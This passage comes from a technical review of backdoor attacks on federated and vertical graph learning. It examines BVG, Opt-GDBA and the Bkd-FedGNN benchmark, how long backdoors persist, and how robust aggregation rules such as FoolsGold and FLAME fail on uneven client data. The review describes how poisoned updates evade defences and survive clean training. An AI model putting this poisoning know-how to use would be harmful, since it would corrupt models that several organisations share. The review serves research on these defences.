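The claim that BVG barely affects clean accuracy has weaker support, because the results include no unattacked model. BVG's accuracy is within about three points of a simpler attack's, which uses a fixed feature trigger, but that attack also poisons training. Chen and colleagues' two-party system was much more accurate on Cora, at 79% to 81%, but its parties first combined their features through secret sharing, so the gap doesn't measure the damage from BVG.

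Like the Opt-GDBA experiments, the BVG experiments don't report the trigger's success rate on an honestly trained model. The closest substitute is GF, an attack that searches for a model's existing weaknesses without planting a backdoor, which succeeded only 16% to 51% of the time. But GF searches on an imitation of the top model, while BVG uses gradients from the real one, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the poisoning contributes to BVG's success.

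### Defences and detection

Yang, Chen and colleagues ruled out defences that prune suspicious edges, because the active party has no access to the attacker's edges. They tested four others, each at five settings:

- DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients, had little effect.
- Gradient compression, which returns only the largest gradient values, also had little effect. Both methods aim to stop parties from inferring labels, and BVG already knows the few it needs.
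- Adversarial neuron pruning removes suspicious units from the top model. It mainly lowered clean accuracy and left the backdoor in place.
- Noise in the embeddings did weaken the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell along with it.

None of these four looks for abnormal embeddings. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured stealth by how far the trigger moves a node's embedding. BVG moved it much less than VILLAIN did, but the researchers had set VILLAIN's trigger to ten times its default strength. The simpler attacks moved embeddings slightly less than BVG but succeeded less often.

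BVG's success is measured by how similar its trigger makes the attacker's embeddings of different nodes, and this similarity may expose the attack. The active party receives these embeddings, which are nearly identical when the trigger works, and could look for nodes whose embeddings are almost the same from one party but different from the others. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple score of how unusual an embedding is separated clean from triggered inputs almost perfectly whenever an attack worked well. They tested nine attacks on vertical models without graphs, but not BVG, so it is unknown whether such a score would detect it.

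The trigger's size is also uncertain. The paper rejects a fixed feature trigger as unrealistic because its values exceed the data's normal range. It lists BVG's trigger on Pubmed at 0.01, within the feature range of 0.0729. But the paper's experimental settings give a limit of 0.08 for Pubmed, which would put BVG's trigger outside the range too. The active party can't see the features, so this matters mostly if the attacker's own company checks its data.

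### Which assumptions are demanding

BVG needs labels for a few training nodes. Zhao and colleagues argue that a passive party usually doesn't know what the model predicts or how many classes there are, let alone which records belong to the target class. By their standard, no existing attack on vertical learning is practical, and BVG wouldn't be either. Yang, Chen and colleagues concede that needing labels departs from the usual setting but argue that an attacker could buy a few.

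How easily an attacker can learn the labels it needs depends on who can see the outcome. A shop that supplies purchase data for a bank's loan model could easily learn that four of its customers got loans, though those customers would also have to be in the bank's training data. If the labels are internal risk grades that customers never see, the shop would need a source inside the bank. The attacker also has to be one of the companies, or someone who controls its systems, because planting the backdoor requires the gradients.

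The parties must also hold data on the same nodes. *Vertical Federated Learning Hybrid Local Pre-training* (2024) describes a shortage of shared records as a common problem in real applications. BVG's experiments avoid it by giving every party all the nodes of a public graph and splitting the features and edges at random. Real companies would hold different kinds of information, such as payments and friendships, and one might have far more useful features than another. There are few real systems to compare with, since organisations have deployed very few, according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

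Results from vertical learning without graphs suggest caution about success rates obtained on artificial splits. VILLAIN succeeded 87% to 99% of the time in BVG's experiments, but only 0.04% to 55% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, which used the same training set-up for every attack and five datasets with realistic divisions between parties. The 55% came from a dataset with two classes, where guessing would do nearly as well. Another attack's success rate in the benchmark fell from 100% to zero within two epochs and returned to 100% two epochs later. BVG's retention step addresses this kind of instability, but its stability has not been tested on data that companies collected separately.

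## Uneven client data and how long a backdoor lasts

Several of the attacks described so far used data divided evenly among the clients, and in nearly all of them the malicious clients kept poisoning until training ended. Members of a real consortium hold different kinds of data, and a malicious member may take part for only a while. Uneven data could make a backdoor weaker or stronger, and the backdoor could fade once the attacker leaves.

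### The Bkd-FedGNN benchmark

Liu and colleagues built the Bkd-FedGNN benchmark to measure conditions like these one at a time. The results below come from their 2023 preprint. The preprint and the abstract of the 2025 ECML PKDD conference paper both give the benchmark's scale as 13 datasets and 1,725 configurations.

The benchmark splits an attack into two steps. A generation function $\varphi$ makes the trigger $g_\tau$, and an injection function $a$ places it in a graph with features $X$ and adjacency matrix $A$:

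$$g_\tau=\varphi(X,A),\qquad A_{\text{poisoned}}=a(g_\tau,A)$$

Any trigger generator can be combined with any placement method. Four generators are universal, so their triggers don't depend on the graph under attack. One uses the Erdős–Rényi method, and the others produce small-world graphs, graphs with a few highly connected nodes, and graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. The two adaptive generators, GTA and UGBA, fit the trigger to each graph, but UGBA works only at node level. The attacker can place the trigger on random nodes, the best-connected nodes or nodes with high clustering scores.

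In node-level tasks, each client holds one subgraph. A malicious client adds triggers around some of its training nodes and gives those nodes the target label. Because its poisoned and clean nodes belong to the same graph, message passing can carry a trigger's influence to clean neighbours. This cannot happen in graph-level tasks, where every example is a separate graph.

Seven datasets are single large graphs: three citation networks, two co-authorship networks and two networks of products that Amazon customers bought together. The other six are collections of graphs, mostly molecules and proteins. With five trigger types, three positions and three architectures (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), each dataset has 45 combinations, or 585 in all. The remaining 1,140 configurations change a single factor and hold the rest at default values, so the benchmark has no run that combines, say, uneven data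 with a late attack. By default, one of five clients is malicious, it poisons 10% of its data starting in the first round, and all clients take part in every round. The trigger has three nodes at node level and usually 10% of the average graph's nodes at graph level.

### Trigger type, position and size

At node level, adaptive triggers succeeded more often than universal ones on most models, but at graph level universal triggers did better. A three-node trigger has only four possible shapes, counting the one with no edges, so the adaptive triggers' lead at node level probably comes from something other than shape, such as the features of the trigger's nodes.

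The ranking of triggers depends on the experiment, and GTA's success seems to depend heavily on the dataset and the model. The benchmark's best graph-level attack on GCN, which put small-world triggers on nodes with high clustering scores, succeeded 82% of the time, while GTA triggers on random nodes succeeded only about 13.87% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues used GAT with the same shares of malicious clients and poisoned data, and in their experiments GTA almost always succeeded except on DD.

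At node level, triggers worked much better on the best-connected and most clustered nodes than on random ones. At graph level, they worked better on those nodes only for GCN, while random placement worked better for GAT and GraphSAGE. The GCN result is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found on Twitter data.

The next table shows whether attack success rose or fell as each factor increased. The trends in the preprint's main text often differ from those in its appendix, which covers additional datasets.

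| Factor | Node level, main text | Node level, appendix | Graph level, main text | Graph level, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | up for GCN, down for GAT and GraphSAGE | little effect | up | up |
| Malicious clients | up for GCN and GAT, down for GraphSAGE | down | up for GAT and GraphSAGE, down for GCN | up |
| Poisoning rate | slightly down | up on most datasets | up | up on most datasets |
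| Later start | down | down on most datasets | down | down on most datasets |
| Overlap between clients | up | no consistent effect | does not apply | does not apply |

Larger triggers had little room to improve node-level attacks because most already succeeded more than 90% of the time with a three-node trigger.

### More malicious clients

Adding malicious clients can lower the success rate. One possible reason is that the benchmark averages success over the malicious clients. They attack independently, so each extra one adds another backdoor for the shared model to learn, and the average can fall even as the total harm grows. The benchmark also includes the case where all five clients are malicious. The transferred success rate is meaningless in that case because there are no honest clients left to attack.

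Yang and colleagues also tested Opt-GDBA with only one malicious client, which poisoned 10% of its graphs. With the learned trigger size, the attack still scored between 0.67 and 0.78, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 in the main experiments. It scored 0.76 on MUTAG, but if that dataset's 125 training graphs were split evenly among the 20 clients, the malicious client would have about six, and 10% of six is less than one graph. So little poisoning can hardly have had much effect on the shared model. The score probably comes mostly from weaknesses that a model trained without poisoning would also have, and from test graphs that were already in the target class.

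In the same set of experiments, Yang and colleagues still scored 0.74 on DD with four malicious clients that each poisoned a tenth of their graphs. The small amount of poisoned data therefore can't be the whole reason Opt-GDBA succeeded only 3% of the time on DD in the comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues. This makes the different model, trigger size and length of training more likely causes.

### Overlap and the spread to honest clients

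The benchmark's overlap rate, which sets how many extra nodes the clients share at node level, ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that shared nodes help a backdoor reach honest clients through the edges between pieces of the graph. The results only partly support this. In the appendix, attack success dipped at an overlap of 0.2 on the Computers dataset and stayed about level on the CS co-authorship network. Clean accuracy rose with overlap on most datasets, probably because every client saw more of the graph.

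In node-level tasks, the backdoor spread to honest clients more with GCN than with GAT or GraphSAGE, but in graph-level tasks it spread much more with GAT and GraphSAGE. A consortium therefore couldn't lower its risk in both settings by choosing a single architecture.

### Three ways to make client data uneven

Bkd-FedGNN compares a random division of the data with three uneven ones. One of them applies at node level and two at graph level.

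At node level, Liu and colleagues divide the graph with the Louvain method, which groups nodes into communities with many edges inside and few between them. The method does not use labels, but papers on the same subject in a citation network tend to cite each other, so a community will often contain mostly one or two subjects and the labels become uneven.

At graph level, one division makes the label proportions uneven and the other makes the number of graphs uneven. For the first, Liu and colleagues don't give the probability of assigning a label's graphs to a particular client, or explain how five clients share the two labels that most of the datasets have. How uneven numbers affect an attack should depend on which clients get the most graphs. The benchmark's training objective weights each client by its amount of data, so a malicious client with half of the graphs would have half the total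 influence, compared with a fifth under an even split.

### Attack success on uneven data

In node-level tasks, attacks succeeded more often on the random division than on the Louvain one. In graph-level tasks, GCN was more vulnerable when the data were evenly divided, while GAT and GraphSAGE were more vulnerable under both uneven divisions. Liu and colleagues plot these results but describe only their direction, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

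The two divisions in the node-level comparison differ in how many edges they keep, as well as in how even the data is. A random division cuts most of the graph's edges. In Cora, a paper has about 3.9 neighbours on average. If each of five clients gets a random fifth of the papers, and edges between clients are removed, a paper keeps only about 0.8 of its neighbours, plus a few more from the overlap. Suppose a trigger joins a paper by one edge, and a layer averages the paper with its neighbours. The trigger's node then makes up about 36% of that average in the random division, but about 17% if all the original neighbours are still there. The Louvain division keeps most edges inside the pieces, so it is closer to the second case. Attacks may therefore do better on the random division because its pieces are sparse, whether or not the clients' data are alike.

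Yang and colleagues tested uneven labels at the graph level. In one experiment, each client held graphs of only one label. In another, the mix of labels varied between clients. For example, one client's graphs might be 90% one label and another's 90% the other label. The table gives Opt-GDBA's scores with the learned trigger size.

| Dataset | Even division | One label per client | Different label mixtures |
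|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MUTAG | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| PROTEINS | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DD | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| COLLAB | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| RDT-M5K | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Uneven client data hardly changed the attack's success. Mild unevenness reduced it slightly more than extreme unevenness did, by up to five points, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise.

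Clean accuracy with one label per client also stayed within a point of its value for the even division. This is surprising because a client with only one label can reduce its training loss by always predicting that label, so the clients should pull the shared model in different directions. With this division, a malicious client whose graphs all belong to the target class has none to relabel, so it can only plant triggers in graphs that already have the target label. If the labels are spread evenly over the clients of a two-class dataset, about half of the malicious clients are in this position. That may not matter on BITCOIN, because Opt-GDBA scored 0.98 there even with half as many malicious clients.

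Work outside graph data has reported a stronger effect. *FedGraph* (2026), which despite its name deals with federated training of language models, controls the unevenness with a parameter $\alpha$, where smaller values mean more uneven data. With plain averaging and $\alpha=0.1$, the attacks succeeded 61.82% of the time on average. The paper concludes that uneven data substantially amplify backdoors, but also reports high success when the data were evenly divided. Uneven data can also help an attacker by weakening server-side defences, which *FedBAP* (2025) reports for most of the image defences it tested.

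### Starting late

Bkd-FedGNN also varies the round in which poisoning begins, from the first round to the halfway point. Attacks that started later still worked but generally succeeded less often.

Averaging alone doesn't explain this. Most node-level runs last 200 rounds and graph-level runs last 1,000, so an attacker who starts halfway through still has 100 or 500 rounds left. In the crude model of averaging used earlier, the backdoor is within about 1% of its final strength after 14 rounds, so a late start should make no difference. In practice, a model that has already learned its main task may be harder to change, especially if the learning rate falls during training.

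These experiments don't measure durability, because the attacker is still poisoning when training ends.

### Clean training after the attack

Honest updates gradually dilute a backdoor once poisoning stops. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey of federated learning in general, links this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. According to the survey, attackers in practice often control 1% of clients or fewer, and attack designers made durability an explicit goal only in 2021. Some attackers try to make the backdoor last by changing only part of the model's parameters. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues aim for the same result by training the model on a fuller set of combinations of the trigger's pieces. They report that 120 rounds after the attack, its success rate on a dataset of traffic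 signs was more than 50% above the baseline's.

For graphs, the main evidence is a test of Opt-GDBA. After the usual training, Yang and colleagues trained for another 200 rounds on clean graphs only, which doubled the length of training for most of the datasets. They repeated the test with triggers of three, four and five nodes and with three shares of malicious clients. The table shows how many points the score fell during the clean rounds, averaged over the six datasets.

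| Malicious share of clients | 3-node trigger | 4-node trigger | 5-node trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 4.5 | 26.5 |

With three or four nodes, the backdoor barely weakened. It fell from 0.90 to 0.87 over 200 rounds, a loss of less than 0.02% per round. In the crude model, honest training removes a tenth of the backdoor each round, which would leave almost nothing after 200 rounds. Clean graphs may do little to change the model's response to the trigger, because training changes a model in proportion to its errors on the training data, and an honest client's data contain no triggered graphs on which the model could be wrong.

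The large fall in the last cell is harder to explain. It occurred on every dataset.

| Dataset | Before clean training | After 200 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| MUTAG | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| PROTEINS | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| DD | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| COLLAB | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| RDT-M5K | 0.92 | 0.60 |

These falls are larger than they look because the scores include test graphs that already had the target label. PROTEINS has 220 test graphs in one class and 150 in the other. If all the target-class graphs kept their label, the share of other graphs that the trigger flipped fell from at least 90% to between 14% and 41%, depending on which class was the target. On MUTAG, two thirds of the test graphs belong to one class, so a trigger with no effect could score about 0.65 if that class was the target.

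Strangely, the attack with the most malicious clients and the largest trigger is the one that fades, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why. Clean graphs with dense groups of nodes, which look like a five-node trigger, may teach the model to stop responding to it, but COLLAB's graphs are by far the densest and COLLAB lost the least. The jump from 7 points to 26.5 between neighbouring cells also looks more like a threshold than a gradual effect. A few scores in the test look unreliable. The RDT-M5K score for four-node triggers and 20% malicious clients rose from 0.89 to 0.94 during clean training, and the starting score for DD with four-node triggers and 30% malicious clients is 0.80 in this test but 0.90 in the paper's full results.

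Yang and colleagues call the attack persistent based on their results with smaller triggers, which support the claim for triggers of a fixed size. The persistence test leaves out the version with a learned trigger size, which gave the best results in the main experiments. That version uses up to five nodes per graph, averaging between 3.2 and 4.7 depending on the dataset, so its triggers are close to the size at which the attack stopped being persistent.

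The test also includes no random triggers, so it can't show whether learned triggers last longer. It doesn't separate the planted backdoor from weaknesses the model would have had without poisoning. Further clean training can't remove weaknesses that arise from clean training, so part of Opt-GDBA's apparent persistence may not come from poisoning.

Yang and colleagues don't state whether the malicious clients leave during the clean rounds or stay and train honestly. A client that stays keeps receiving the shared model, so it can continue tuning its trigger generator to each new version without sending poisoned updates. An expelled attacker has to use the generator it last trained.

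### Uneven data and durability together

No published experiment on graphs appears to vary both the unevenness of the data and the length of clean training afterwards. Yang and colleagues tested the two separately, and Bkd-FedGNN always keeps poisoning until the end. The nearest experiment, in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), uses images. Malicious clients poison an unevenly divided CIFAR-10 for 400 rounds under the FLAME defence and then leave. The success rate of the paper's own attack, EDBA, stayed high afterwards, while those of two older attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, gradually declined. The data were equally uneven for all three, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can persist on uneven data after the attackers leave, but not whether the unevenness helped.

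There are two reasons to expect a backdoor to last longer when client data is uneven. First, honest clients with different data send updates that partly cancel out when averaged, so the shared model changes less, including the part that holds the backdoor. Second, the clean graphs most likely to weaken a backdoor are those that resemble triggered graphs but have other labels, and one or two clients may hold all of them. If the server samples only some clients in each round, many rounds would include none of those clients.

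There are equally good reasons to expect uneven data to shorten a backdoor's life. When clients' data are alike and the shared model already fits them, honest training changes the model little, so the backdoor remains. When the data are uneven, the shared model fits no client exactly, and each client keeps pulling it towards its own data, even late in training. Those larger changes could disturb the backdoor.

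How much of this pull survives averaging depends partly on chance. Suppose each client in a two-class dataset holds one label, and the server samples 20 of 40 clients, the numbers Yang and colleagues use. On average, ten of the sampled clients hold the target class, and in nearly nine rounds out of ten the number is between 8 and 12. With 12 against 8, the pull of four clients is left over, which is a fifth of one client's change after averaging. Some rounds would push the model towards the target label and others away from it, so the backdoor's success might swing from round to round without steadily declining.

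The attacker's departure can also change the mix of classes in the training data. If a malicious client held most of the target-class graphs, the model may partly forget that class after the client leaves, and the backdoor would probably weaken too. If the client held most of the graphs from another class, the model would get little further training on that class and might start assigning the target label to its graphs even without a trigger. Neither effect can occur when clients hold equal random shares, since the remaining clients still have graphs of every class.

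An experiment could separate these possibilities by dividing one dataset at several levels of unevenness and training a model on each version until the backdoor reaches the same success rate. After the malicious clients leave, the researchers would track the success rate and the size of the honest updates over the following rounds. A clean model trained on each division would provide the baseline. Since the success rate could vary from one round to the next, a single measurement after 200 rounds, like the one Yang and colleagues took, might be unusually high or low.

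## Do standard robust aggregation rules stop these backdoors?

Most of the attacks so far faced a server that averages the updates it receives. Research on federated learning offers many aggregation rules to replace the plain average, mostly tested on images. The server receives no graphs, only each client's update $u_i$, the difference between the model the client returned and the one it downloaded. A malicious client also trains on clean graphs, so its update mostly resembles an honest client's. Each rule therefore tests for one particular way a malicious update might stand out.

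### Rules that limit length and extreme values

Norm clipping limits how long an update can be. The server sets a bound $S$ and shrinks any longer update to that length:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i\cdot\min\big(1,\ S/\lVert u_i\rVert\big)$$

Norm clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a set bound, stops a client from scaling up its update to outweigh the others. Most backdoor attacks on graphs don't scale their updates, so clipping leaves them unchanged. A bound low enough to weaken these attacks would weaken honest clients' updates just as much.

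The trimmed mean handles each model parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for the parameter, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. The median keeps only the middle value. Both rules work if the malicious values lie at the ends.

Suppose three malicious clients change a parameter by 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and seven honest clients change it by amounts between −0.05 and 0.05. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values removes all the malicious ones. If the honest changes are instead −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.03, the trimmed mean is 0.14 and the median is 0.15. Both are further from the honest average than the plain average of all ten values, which is 0.095. Trimming removes mostly honest values in this case because the malicious ones are not extreme. Honest graph clients' changes can easily vary this much.

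### Rules that compare clients with each other

Krum scores each client's update by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the most that the server expects to be malicious. The update with the lowest score becomes the new global update. Krum relies on honest updates lying close together, and its guarantee requires $n>2f+2$. With five clients, the guarantee therefore covers only one malicious client, while Xu and colleagues used two or three. Krum also tends not to select an honest client whose graphs are unlike the other clients' graphs.

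FoolsGold defends against an attacker who runs many accounts that all push the model the same way, so it reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. It relies on honest clients sending different updates because their data differ, and on malicious clients sending similar ones. A distributed attack on graphs can break the second assumption, because its malicious clients' updates need not be alike.

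FLAME first groups the clients' updates by direction and keeps only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and adds random noise to the averaged model to mask any remaining backdoor. The clustering works only if most clients are honest and send updates that point in roughly the same direction. The noise works only if the backdoor is weak enough to be hidden without ruining the model's performance on the main task.

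FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round the server trains on it to get a reference update $u_0$, and it weights each client by how well the two directions agree:

$$T_i=\max\big(0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\big),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i$$

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority because its reference comes from the server, but the server needs clean, labelled graphs that resemble the clients'. A consortium of chemists could perhaps use a public collection of molecules, but banks have no public equivalent of their customers' transactions.

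### FoolsGold with one attacker and with two

Xu and colleagues tested FoolsGold against both of their attacks, using the same datasets and five clients. On TRIANGLES, the distributed attack's success rate held steady with GraphSAGE and rose with GAT, though GAT's test accuracy fell. The shared-trigger attack, which has a single malicious client, became much more successful with all three architectures. With GraphSAGE, its success rate rose by about 20%, while test accuracy fell by more than 20%.

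The way FoolsGold calculates its weights explains this. For each client it adds up the updates from all rounds so far, giving a vector $h_i$, and scores the client by its closest match:

$$\alpha_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

It then divides every score by the largest one and applies a steep function, $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+0.5$, limited to values between 0 and 1. A client whose score is below about 38% of the largest gets no weight, and one above about 62% gets full weight. The next table shows two cases with five clients, without a correction step that wouldn't change the result.

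| Case | Client | Similarity to closest match | Score | Score divided by largest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | attacker | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One attacker | each honest client | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Two attackers | each attacker | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two attackers | each honest client | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The lone attacker has no partner to resemble. The four honest clients resemble each other, so FoolsGold treats them as the conspirators.

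These made-up similarities give weights close to those Xu and colleagues measured. In the shared-trigger attack, the malicious client had a weight of 1.00 and every honest client 0.00, with no variation between runs. The server was in effect replacing the global model with the attacker's model in every round. That model had learned from only a fifth of the training data, which explains the lost accuracy, and averaging no longer diluted the backdoor. The effect may also reinforce itself, because a model that follows one client fits the other clients' data poorly, so their updates would all correct it in similar ways.

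In the distributed attack, FoolsGold gave both malicious clients a weight of 1.00 and the three honest clients weights of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.78. If the server divided by the total weight, the attackers made up about 45% of the average, compared with 40% without the defence. Attackers therefore escape FoolsGold if they resemble each other less than the honest clients do.

On the two molecular datasets, FoolsGold slightly raised the success rate of both attacks and barely changed clean accuracy. It therefore does not always give all the weight to a lone attacker, and whether it does depends on how similar the honest clients are.

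### A withdrawn result on FLAME

In their 2022 conference abstract, Xu and colleagues state that both attacks are robust against two state-of-the-art defences and conclude that federated graph learning needs defences of its own. The two defences were FoolsGold and FLAME. In a footnote to a later version of the paper, they explain that their implementation of FLAME contained a mistake. They withdraw the claim that FLAME fails against their attack and say they have informed FLAME's developers.

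The later version tests only FoolsGold, so it doesn't replace the claim with a corrected result or show that FLAME works. Xu and colleagues' explanation for the failure, that malicious updates on graphs are too unlike each other to detect, now applies only to FoolsGold. FLAME doesn't require malicious updates to resemble each other anyway, since it tries to identify an honest majority and discards the other updates.

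Despite the correction, Zhu and colleagues still cite Xu and colleagues for the original, general conclusion that defences from ordinary federated learning struggle on graphs, although they also ran their own tests.

### Results in the papers on graph defences

Most other evidence comes from papers that propose a defence for graphs and use the general rules as baselines. Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, compared fourteen such rules with plain averaging at node level. They used GCN models and random four-node triggers on two citation networks, two co-author networks and one network of Amazon products. Zhu and colleagues tested FoolsGold, FLAME and RLR at graph level, with GIN models and three-node triggers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested FoolsGold and FLAME in *MULTIKD*, also at graph level, with GCN models and triggers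 30% as large as an average graph.

The table gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in per cent. Wan and colleagues report how often the backdoor fails, so their success rates here are 100 minus that figure, averaged over the five networks. "Random" means the random-trigger attack of Xu and colleagues or a close equivalent.

| Paper | Attack | Data | Malicious clients | Division of data | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FoolsGold | FLTrust | FLAME |
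|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | random | five networks | 10% | even | 79 / 87 | 79 / 87 | 78 / 88 | 52 / 86 | 50 / 86 |
| Wan and colleagues | random | five networks | 30% | even | 87 / 84 | 88 / 84 | 83 / 86 | 45 / 84 | 47 / 84 |
| Wan and colleagues | random | five networks | 50% | even | 86 / 86 | 86 / 86 | 88 / 87 | 48 / 85 | 52 / 85 |
| Wan and colleagues | random | five networks | 30% | Louvain | 65 / 81 | 60 / 80 | 64 / 87 | 40 / 86 | 36 / 82 |
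| Wan and colleagues | random | five networks | 30% | uneven features | 51 / 81 | 46 / 82 | 55 / 83 | 44 / 81 | 33 / 80 |
| Wan and colleagues | random | five networks | 30% | uneven labels | 52 / 81 | 59 / 80 | 50 / 80 | 53 / 82 | 51 / 80 |
| Zhu and colleagues | random | NCI1 | 20% | even | 29 / 76 | – | 12 / 78 | – | 13 / 77 |
| Zhu and colleagues | random | PROTEINS | 20% | even | 30 / 66 | – | 27 / 65 | – | 24 / 67 |
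| Zhu and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | NCI1 | 20% | even | 87 / 77 | – | 87 / 73 | – | 58 / 69 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | PROTEINS | 20% | even | 93 / 72 | – | 47 / 71 | – | 95 / 69 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | DD | 20% | even | 79 / 71 | – | 76 / 71 | – | 78 / 71 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | AIDS | 20% | even | 85 / 99 | – | 50 / 98 | – | 43 / 98 |
| Zhu and colleagues | NI-GDBA | NCI1 | 20% | even | 87 / 80 | – | 89 / 77 | – | 85 / 77 |
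| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | random | NCI1 | not stated | even | 32 / 62 | – | 22 / 70 | – | 23 / 73 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | random | PROTEINS | not stated | even | 24 / 67 | – | 29 / 67 | – | 25 / 67 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | NCI1 | not stated | even | 80 / 70 | – | 86 / 72 | – | 58 / 69 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | PROTEINS | not stated | even | 82 / 73 | – | 16 / 73 | – | 12 / 73 |
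| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | DD | not stated | even | 79 / 71 | – | 76 / 71 | – | 78 / 71 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Opt-GDBA | AIDS | not stated | even | 45 / 99 | – | 50 / 98 | – | 43 / 98 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | UGBA | NCI1 | not stated | even | 89 / 64 | – | 11 / 73 | – | 14 / 72 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | UGBA | AIDS | not stated | even | 90 / 99 | – | 94 / 99 | – | 95 / 99 |

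The average for FoolsGold with uneven labels covers only four networks, because Wan and colleagues' table repeats the figures of one co-author network for the other. Plain averaging also had a success rate of 50% on those four networks.

None of the three papers gives results for Krum or norm clipping. Only Wan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, which did no better than the plain average on evenly divided data. The median (86%) and RLR (87%) also made almost no difference there. RLR reverses the update of any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.

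FLTrust and FLAME did better, cutting the attack success rate by roughly a third to a half on evenly distributed data with almost no loss of accuracy. Their results barely changed as the malicious share rose from 10% to 50%, although FLAME is supposed to need an honest majority. The runs may differ in more than the malicious share, because plain averaging on the Amazon network was 91% accurate with 10% or 50% malicious clients but 82% accurate with 30%.

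In the tests with 10% malicious clients (probably one client in ten), attack success rate and accuracy under FoolsGold were both close to those under plain averaging. The honest clients there may have differed enough from each other to keep their weights, unlike those in the TRIANGLES experiment.

### How uneven data hides a malicious update

The best evidence on uneven data comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested four ways of dividing data among clients, with 30% of the clients malicious. The undefended attack was weaker when the graph was split into Louvain communities or features were uneven, and FLAME still reduced its success rate by 29 and 18 points, respectively. With uneven labels, however, FLAME changed the success rate by only one point and FLTrust did not change it. On the PubMed citation network, the success rate was 89% with plain averaging, 86% with FLAME and 91% with FLTrust.

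A simple calculation shows how differences between clients' data can hide a backdoor. Suppose each update has a part of length 1 in the direction that helps everyone and a perpendicular part that reflects the client's own data. A malicious client adds a backdoor part of length 0.5, perpendicular to both. If the part specific to each client is zero, an honest update has a cosine similarity of 1 with the common direction and a malicious one 0.89, so a filter can separate them. But if that part has a length between 0.8 and 1.2 for honest clients and 1 for the malicious one, the honest similarities range from 0.64 to 0.78 and the malicious one is 0.67. A threshold that excludes the malicious client would then also exclude some honest clients.

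Uneven labels may be especially helpful to the attacker because they make poisoned data less unusual. The malicious client relabels some of its nodes, which gives it more nodes with the target label. When labels are uneven, some honest clients hold just as many of these nodes, and their updates also push the model towards that label. Louvain pieces also differ in their labels, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

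An aggressive filter can do more harm than the attack. DnC, which discards outlying updates, reduced the attack's success rate on Louvain pieces from 65% to 34%, about as much as FLAME did. But average accuracy fell from 81% to 57%, compared with a loss of about four points on even data. DnC presumably discarded many honest clients' updates along with the malicious ones.

Wan and colleagues examined another rule, FreqFed, which groups clients by the low-frequency components of their updates. They plotted those components in two dimensions for Louvain pieces and found malicious and honest clients mixed together, with some honest clients far from each other. This supports the explanation that the rules fail because honest clients form no clear cluster. However, the plot covers only one rule, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a general rule on uneven data.

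The type of trigger also affects how well an experiment can test a defence. On Louvain partitions, two other kinds of random trigger, one based on small-world graphs and one with a few well-connected nodes, succeeded only about 25% of the time under plain averaging, and FLAME did not change that rate. Because these attacks usually fail even without a defence, such results could make a weak rule look safe.

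### Conflicts between the papers

At graph level, the published results conflict. Zhu and colleagues report that Opt-GDBA succeeded 95% of the time against FLAME on PROTEINS, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 12%. For FoolsGold, the figures are 47% and 16%. Differences in architecture and trigger size might explain part of the gap, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the larger trigger, which would normally make the attack more successful.

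The two papers' figures for Opt-GDBA on DD also match to two decimals for plain averaging, FoolsGold and FLAME, although the papers describe different setups. One describes GIN models and a three-node trigger, and the other describes GCN models and a trigger of 30% of the average graph, which is about 85 nodes on DD. Separate runs under those conditions would not give identical results. The papers share three authors, so one may have reused the other's baselines.

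Other table entries look like copying errors. On PROTEINS, the undefended random attack in one paper has the same success rate and accuracy, 24.09% and 67.11%, as the attack under FLAME in the other. On AIDS, both papers give a 43.24% success rate for Opt-GDBA under FLAME, but the undefended rate is 84.62% in one and 44.62% in the other. These two figures differ by one digit, and depending on which is correct, FLAME either roughly halved the success rate or barely changed it. Zhu and colleagues' best result for RLR against Opt-GDBA, on DD, is identical to the result they give for a different defence against a different attack.

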